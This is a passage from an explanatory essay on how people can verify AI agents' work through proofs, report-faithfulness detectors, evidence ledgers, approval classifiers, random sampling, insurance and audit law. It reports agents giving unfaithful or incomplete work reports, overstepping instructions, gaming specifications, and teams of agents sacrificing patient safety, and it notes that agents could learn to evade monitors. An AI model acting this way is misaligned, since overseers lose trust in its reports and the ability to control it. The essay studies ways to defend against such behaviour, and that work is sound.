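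For ordinary software, the hard part of a proof is often writing the specification. The programmer at the online shop might ask for a proof that no order gets the same discount twice. An agent could satisfy that by removing discounts, so she would have to add that every valid code still works, and then cover refunds and cancelled orders. Eisele (2026) argues in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* that work with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable, but that will never be possible for a marketing plan.

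### Correct papers that their authors can't explain

A machine-checked proof can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, addresses this problem in *Explaining the New Policies*. It states that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry about talks where the speaker can't answer basic questions.

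For STOC 2027, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, so a paper with a flawless Lean proof could be rejected because its author can't explain it. Authors may not use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof.

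The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list has 1,665. If the 99 committee members divided up the videos, each would have about seven hours to watch. Reading the papers would take far longer, so asking authors for an explanation is a fairly quick way to check their understanding. But authors can rehearse a talk about something they barely understand. The organisers describe all the new rules as experiments.

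theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a blogger who found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts, and predicted that people would eventually write enlightening versions but that this would take time. Human mathematicians already write explanations to go with Axiom's formal proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

This lag matters for verification too, because people need to know the field to notice that a formal statement wrongly includes zero or that a definition is slightly off. If fewer mathematicians learn why theorems are true, fewer will be able to make these checks, which Lean cannot do. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI, but they warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

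### Comparing the report with the action record

Most delegated work has no theorem to prove, but an overseer can still compare an agent's claims with its action record. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues present FaithDetector, a tool they built for this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The tool picks out each checkable claim in a report, compares the claim with the record up to that point, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason.

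They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already checked. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The percentages below are theirs, and the approximate counts are calculated from them.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87% (about 420) | 60% (about 290) |
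| Unfaithful claims missed | 13% (about 60) | 40% (about 195) |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |
| False alarms | About 40 | About 80 |

FaithDetector scored 93% on macro-F1, which combines misses and false alarms for both faithful and unfaithful claims, while the simple request scored 80%. An overseer who checked only the claims FaithDetector flagged would review about 460 instead of 2,356. About 3% of the claims it didn't flag were unfaithful, compared with a fifth of all the claims.

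In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more. FaithDetector caught this error, which the simple request missed. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there.

The people who checked the reports may have made some of the same mistakes as the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. Yang and colleagues also warn that training agents against an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it. An agent would also pass if it truthfully reported bad work, such as replacing a good checkout page with a confusing one.

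### Reports that show their evidence

Checking takes less effort if the report shows where to look. In a claim-to-evidence ledger, each claim appears beside the record that supports it, the version and conditions that the record covers, and whatever remains unchecked. Yang and colleagues propose reports with these elements. For the overnight fix at the online shop, a ledger might look like this:

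| Claim | Action record | What the record covers | Still to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount applies only once | Trial order at 03:08 | One order with one code | Orders with two codes |
| All tests pass | Test run at 03:10 | The version before the edit at 03:15 | The final version |
| No customer data changed | None | Nothing | Last night's backup |

The programmer can see at once that the tests ran before the last edit, which the agent's original summary did not show. Yang and colleagues describe a real session in which an agent reported "All clean" after a checking tool printed that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. That line showed only that the tool had run, and a later check found an error. Anyone who saw the line beside the agent's report would have had reason to question the claim.

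A ledger also reduces how much an overseer has to search. In a typical session from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, an overseer might open four entries instead of reading 59. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, similarly argues for shipping code changes with evidence that they work, because otherwise someone else has to do the checking.

If the agent fills in the ledger, however, it chooses the evidence and may cite a real test that shows very little, so the harness should supply the entries from the action record. The overseer should also choose some rows in advance, such as a list of files the agent never opened, because an agent can otherwise leave out an awkward subject, as many did in OverclaimBench. Rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims could make omissions more common, so Yang and colleagues suggest testing whether a scoring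 system can tell an accurate report from an overcautious one. They haven't yet tested whether ledgers help people make better decisions.

### An AI that approves another AI's actions

Action records and ledgers help after the work is done, but some actions need to be checked before they happen. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Its main reasons were that people approve almost every request, that constant prompts interrupt long tasks, and that its classifier had blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers had.

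Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a bad action. A fast filter checks each action first and leans towards blocking, then a slower step reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach, and after repeated blocks a person takes over.

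In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents, this version blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If 20 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would, at the measured rates, stop 16 or 17 of them and block about 40 harmless ones.

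The classifier raised few false alarms, so it probably didn't do well in the August trial by blocking nearly everything, although the two tests used different versions of the classifier and different actions. Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test the classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

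The classifier checks whether an action is safe and authorised, not whether the work is good. In the version Anthropic describes, ordinary edits to files inside a project don't go through it. It could stop an agent from deleting the shop's order history, but it would not detect that the discount still applied twice. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

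### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some work may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The agent had probably misread the request in the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from persuading it, but doesn't help if two similar models independently make the same misreading. The user is better placed to catch this mistake because she knows what she meant.

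A checker that shares an agent's blind spots also does better in tests than in use. Suppose a model can recognise 80% of the faults in code. If a tester plants 100 faults, the model finds 80. But suppose an agent using that model reviews its own code and removes every fault it recognises before handing it in. If the code had 100 faults, the 20 it can't recognise remain. A second copy of the model will probably find few of these, so its catch rate will be close to zero despite its 80% test score.

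In practice, a second copy may do somewhat better, because models don't give the same answer every time and a fresh copy can approach the code differently. The reviewers in the Bun port found real faults. Using a model from another developer, or giving the checker different evidence, may help more. For example, a checker that looks up a refund in the database doesn't have to rely on the agent's beliefs about whether it went through.

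A firm should test a checking model on faults that the agent's own review missed and that people, including customers, found later. Planted faults are easier to produce, but they may be ones that both the agent and the checking model can already detect.

### How many random checks are enough

An overseer who can't inspect everything can inspect a random sample. If 1% of the items are faulty, n random checks have a 0.99ⁿ chance of finding no faults. That chance drops below 5% at 299 checks, so 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, provided the overseer recognises every fault she looks at.

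This calculation doesn't use the total number of items. She needs at most 299 checks, even if there are a million items, and slightly fewer if the total is small, about 260 for 1,000 items.

Random checks help a lot when agents produce a lot of work. AAIF's *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* describes how the company A Place for Mom built a software platform with agents and merged 2,822 changes in ten months. At an hour each, reading every change would take 2,822 hours, while checking a random sample of 299 would take 299 hours. With ten times as many changes, a full reading would take ten times as long, but the sample would still take 299 hours.

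A few checks are enough to find a common fault. If 37% of an agent's reports contain an unfaithful claim, as in Yang and colleagues' sample, carefully checking seven random reports has a more than 95% chance of finding at least one such claim. An overseer who has never checked her agent's reports could therefore learn a good deal in an afternoon.

A clean sample can still leave serious faults undetected. After 299 clean checks, an overseer has good evidence that fewer than 1% of the items are faulty, but among 100,000 items that could still leave nearly 1,000 faults. As with the 737 MAX, one fault may matter more than all the others, so she still has to examine the most dangerous parts separately. She should also choose the sample after the agent has finished, so the agent can't know which items she will check.

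The sample is informative only about similar work. If the developer updates the model every month, last month's checks may be a poor guide to this month's work. At 2,822 changes in ten months, there would be about 282 a month, perhaps three of them faulty. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty change, the overseer would have to check about 178 of the 282, or nearly two thirds. A firm whose agents do many kinds of work has a similar problem, because each kind needs its own sample.

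### What sampling does to skill

The calculation changes if the overseer misses some of the faults she looks at. If she has a chance d of recognising a fault, each check finds one with probability 0.01 × d, and she needs more checks:

| Share of faults she recognises (d) | Checks needed | Chance that 299 checks find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 5% |
| 50% | 598 | 22% |
| 25% | 1,197 | 47% |
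| 10% | 2,995 | 74% |

An overseer whose skill has slipped may not know that she needs more checks. If she thinks she recognises every fault but recognises only a quarter, her 299 checks will turn up no faults almost half the time, and she will conclude that the agent is more reliable than it is. If she can't recognise a certain kind of fault, she won't find it however many checks she makes.

Sampling can also contribute to the loss of skill. Osmani recalls in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Team members also incidentally learned how their system fitted together by reading one another's changes. A team that reads one change in a hundred learns much less, so it may have excellent evidence about the overall fault rate but nobody who understands the payment code when it breaks.

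A firm could at least measure how good its auditors are by planting faults, and 100 of them would be enough to estimate d to within about ten percentage points. Auditors could also do some of the sampled tasks by hand before seeing the agent's version, which would keep them in practice and give them an independent answer to compare it with. But if a task takes eight hours by hand and one hour to review, doing all 299 sampled tasks by hand would take about 2,400 hours instead of 299, which is more than a year's work for one person.

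## Who pays for verification: auditors, liability and law

At the online shop's rate of $60 an hour, 299 one-hour checks cost about $18,000. Having the auditors first do each eight-hour task by hand would add another $144,000. The firm pays these bills now, but much of the benefit may go to its customers, or to a rival that later hires its well-practised reviewers. Whether anyone spends the money depends largely on who bears the cost of a fault and who chooses the checker. Under some arrangements, the money buys little more than a signature, because someone has to approve the work without anyone being required to stay able to judge it.

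### Expertise that a nuclear operator must keep

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects operators to be "intelligent customers" for any work they buy that could affect safety. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), defines this as the ability to know when work is needed, specify it, set standards, supervise it and evaluate the result. An operator can hire contractors to write its safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. Its own staff don't have to be able to do the detailed analysis, but they must know enough to challenge it and to present the argument to the regulator themselves.

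The operator remains responsible for safety whoever does the work, and its licence requires it to keep adequate staff. Inspectors ask whether contracting out could erode its expertise over time, and what would happen if the only person in a key post were to leave. The required level of supervision depends on how much the work matters to safety. At a new plant, the designer usually knows more than the operator at first, so the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the operator to plan how it will acquire that knowledge. ONR lists the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 among the events that decisions about contractors directly contributed to.

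The operator pays for this expertise, and people living near the plant share the benefit. Since every British operator faces the same rule, none can undercut the others by dismissing its experts. The guide doesn't measure how well the rule works, and no regulator could question the staff of every firm that uses AI agents. But a firm can ask its own managers the inspectors' questions about how they specified the agents' work and how they judged the result. Citing only a summary that reports all tests passed would be a poor answer.

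A nuclear operator can also hire engineers from its contractors, where they learn by doing the work. A firm using agents may lose this source of expertise. If agents replace its contractors, the firm has to train its own experts.

### Paying people to stay in practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose that staff regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, take enforced breaks, and supervise long-running agents in shifts. An overseer who missed planted errors might get a rest, a different task or more training.

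Breaks and shifts are fairly cheap, but they restore reviewers' attention without restoring their skill. Unassisted practice costs more. If ten reviewers each spend a tenth of their time on it, the firm in effect pays one full-time salary for little output. The firm also loses the benefit when a reviewer leaves, so firms have reason to provide less practice than their industry needs.

Mitchell and colleagues also want firms to stop people from approving work they benefit from, and to remove targets that reward volume. The Gujarat trial supports their reasoning, since auditors reported what suited the plants that chose and paid them. A reviewer whose bonus depends on release dates has a similar conflict of interest.

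Another proposal is to track whether reviewers are getting faster while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer could leave a page open for five minutes without reading it, though that wouldn't help her find a planted fault. They haven't tested their proposals together, so a firm that adopts them should measure whether its reviewers catch more faults.

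### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Firms can also change how agents check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, which was impossible. Even treating only 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each, would cost an average of $1,445.

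The teams' programs sacrificed more safety than the single agents' did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. More capable models don't always have larger gaps, though. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

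Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification before dividing up the work, and for one programmer to be responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. Having such a programmer without the specification helped in many cases, but less consistently.

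Single agents probably had an advantage because agents in teams kept to their own pieces of the work. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. Differences in how often agents tested the program, found harm and fixed it accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. Mutual review may have worked better in the Bun port because a reviewer could find a fault there by studying one piece of code, whereas in the sepsis task every piece could work as intended while the whole program sent sick patients home.

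Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to make safety and cost conflict. Naming a safety lead takes little staff time and may greatly benefit the people the program affects. But the lead is another copy of the same model, so its approval is still a report from an agent, and naming one does nothing to preserve human skill.

### Making firms pay for the harm

A firm has more reason to pay for any of these measures if it must compensate the people it harms. If the online shop's customers could recover their half of the loss from each fault, the shop would bear the whole loss, and its threshold for reading changes would fall from 4.8% back to 2.4%.

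Businesses that use AI can be liable for failing to take reasonable care, making misleading claims or breaching regulations, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. They do not generally face strict liability, under which they would have to pay however careful they had been. According to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, AI vendors often cap their liability by contract, which leaves the business that uses the system exposed to third-party claims. That business has a reason to check the agent's work, but the developer, who is better placed to make the agent more reliable, may pay little for its mistakes.

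The verification firms pay for depends partly on what courts accept as reasonable care. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. This is the same rule as for a single overseer, except that it counts everyone's losses. By that test, a shop is careless if it leaves changes unread when 4% of them are faulty. But a court would need to know the fault rate and how many faults a reader would have caught, and checking whether somebody approved the change is much easier. If courts treat approval as proof of care, firms will pay for approvals whether or not the approvers can find faults.

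### What insurers cover and exclude

Most firms insure against liability, so how liability affects their behaviour also depends on their insurers. In 2026 some insurers were excluding AI from their policies while others were starting to sell cover for it.

General liability insurance covers a business that injures someone or damages property. Since January, US insurers have had standard clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest clause covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use these clauses. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns brokers that exclusions are also spreading through professional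 liability policies and that most clients haven't checked their cover. Clients who do check may not find a clause labelled as an AI exclusion, because insurers sometimes narrow cover through new definitions or application questions, according to the law firm Fenwick.

Cyber insurance usually covers events such as a break-in or an attack on a server. An AI agent can cause a loss while using access that its owner gave it, so it isn't clear that such a policy would apply. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their wording. It also lists companies, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, that sell cover for specific AI risks, such as a model performing worse than expected or producing false output.

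Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some risks were explicitly insured and others excluded. Many older policies were "silent", neither mentioning AI nor ruling it out. Leung and colleagues relied on public descriptions of the products, so their results don't show what an insurer would pay on a real claim. They consider the failure of a widely used model the clearest new problem for insurers, because it could lead thousands of customers to claim at once, and insurers normally rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

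### Whether premiums reward checking

Suppose the online shop accepts 1,000 changes a year from its agent, 4% of them faulty, and buys insurance against the whole loss. If nobody reads the changes, the expected loss is $200,000. Reading them all costs $60,000 and halves the loss. An insurer that knew about the reading could cut the premium by up to $100,000, so the shop would have good reason to keep reading the changes. If the insurer charges every shop the same premium, reading costs the shop $60,000 and saves it nothing, so insurance removes its reason to check.

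CSIS, a Washington think tank, hopes for the first outcome in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, with firms improving their governance to get lower premiums. So far there is little sign of it. In July, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that over 90% of insurers' AI exposure was in silent cover and that the risks were largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. If an insurer hasn't priced the risk, it can't offer a discount for reducing it. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it gains if customers distrust their old policies. PYMNTS notes that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

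Some insurers are beginning to ask about a firm's AI practices before offering cover, but they have no standard approach, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. Armilla goes further and requires continuing assessments of the model's quality. These can show how often the model fails, but not whether anyone at the insured firm would notice.

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why an insurer should examine the people who use an AI as well as the AI itself. Suppose two radiology groups use the same AI, but only one still has doctors who can catch its mistakes. Their reports look equally good. The skilled group can distinguish itself by promising large damages for errors, because it expects to pay them less often. Clients will believe the promise only up to the amount that the group and its insurer can pay.

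In Bauer's model, extra insurance makes such promises more informative only if the insurer audits the group's skill. The range of jobs for which a promise can separate the two groups is proportional to the group's own capital plus the insurer's money multiplied by the chance that an audit reveals the group's skill. Suppose the group has $1 million and the insurer offers $4 million with no markup. Compared with no audits, the range is three times as large if an audit reveals the group's skill half the time, and five times as large if it always does. Insurance without audits also weakens the group's reason to keep its doctors in practice. Bauer, who works for a compliance firm, offers no evidence from real insurers, but the model implies that an insurer would have to measure skill for its premiums to preserve it.

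AIUC also certifies AI agents, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. A certifier that depends on its customers' fees has the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors. But an insurer that certifies a bad agent may have to pay claims, so it has a reason to be strict, which those auditors lacked. That reason would be much weaker if the insurer passed most of the risk to other insurers and earned its profit from certificates.

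An exclusion can also encourage a firm to check, because the firm then bears the loss itself. But a small firm may go bankrupt before paying everyone it harmed. Catalini and colleagues therefore suggest that firms using highly autonomous agents should have to buy insurance or post other financial guarantees, in proportion to the possible harm. They accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. They also argue that insurers can't set sensible prices until regulators require standard incident reports and action records that an auditor can inspect.

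### A human overseer required by law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not an ordinary repair to a shop's website. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

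In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that such policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 of them and found that people generally can't provide the oversight they require. Requiring a human overseer can then make a faulty system seem acceptable, so the agency gets to use it, and the overseer may take the blame for mistakes she had little chance of catching.

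The results from Claude Code's testers support part of this argument. The testers had the authority to block dangerous commands but still approved most of them, and telling them about automation bias might not have changed much. Article 14 does require more than a signature, and the Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that such frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at each decision.

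The EU's compliance checks don't fill this gap. For most high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own system. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the developer can generally choose which one, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Green would instead require a government agency, before adopting a system, to show that the proposed oversight works and then submit its evidence to public review. The agency could test the oversight by planting faults in the system's output and publishing the share that its staff caught.

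### Audits of AI companies

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, so bad publicity is likely to be a stronger deterrent for it than the fine.

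These are still self-reports. A company can't report an incident it hasn't found, such as the one Anthropic's first search missed. The rule is cheap to follow and gives outsiders something to compare with later evidence, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to look for incidents.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first law in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The value of these audits will depend on what "independent" means in practice. Gujarat's auditors were also separate businesses, but plants could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. If AI developers can do the same, Illinois should expect lenient audits.

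The reforms that worked in Gujarat suggest a better design. Developers could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, the state could assign auditors at random, and a second team could repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can evaluate the most capable models. Annual audits would at least create steady paid work for people who want to learn how to evaluate them. The audits would build less human skill if auditors handed most of the work to the models they were auditing.

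### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

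Legal backing would address a weakness in METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR depended on the company for access and, in the most important case, let it redact key evidence. If evaluators could also block training, their findings would have consequences. For evaluators working inside a company to be independent, someone other than the company would have to choose them, pay them and decide what they could publish. The government might also need to rotate them, since after years in the same office they can become reluctant to embarrass the company's staff or may hope for a job there.

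Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes a regulator, or a set of rules, that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company proposes the rules for his industry. Anthropic already has staff who write risk reports, while a smaller rival would have to hire people to write theirs.

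The cost of outside reviews alone probably wouldn't keep rivals out. METR's largest review of Anthropic took about half a person-year of work. Twenty such reviews a year would take ten people, or perhaps $5 million if each person cost $500,000. That is 1% of revenue for a company at New York's $500 million threshold and less than 0.01% for Anthropic. Even the smaller company could afford it. The waiting period would cost more, and it would fall on whichever company had the much stronger model, which could well be Anthropic.

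Regulatory capture is a more serious danger in the details of the law. If the leading companies write the tests, control what evaluators can publish or supply most of the regulator's experts, the law could certify whatever they already do. They would gain official approval that smaller rivals might struggle to get, and the public would still rely on the companies' word.
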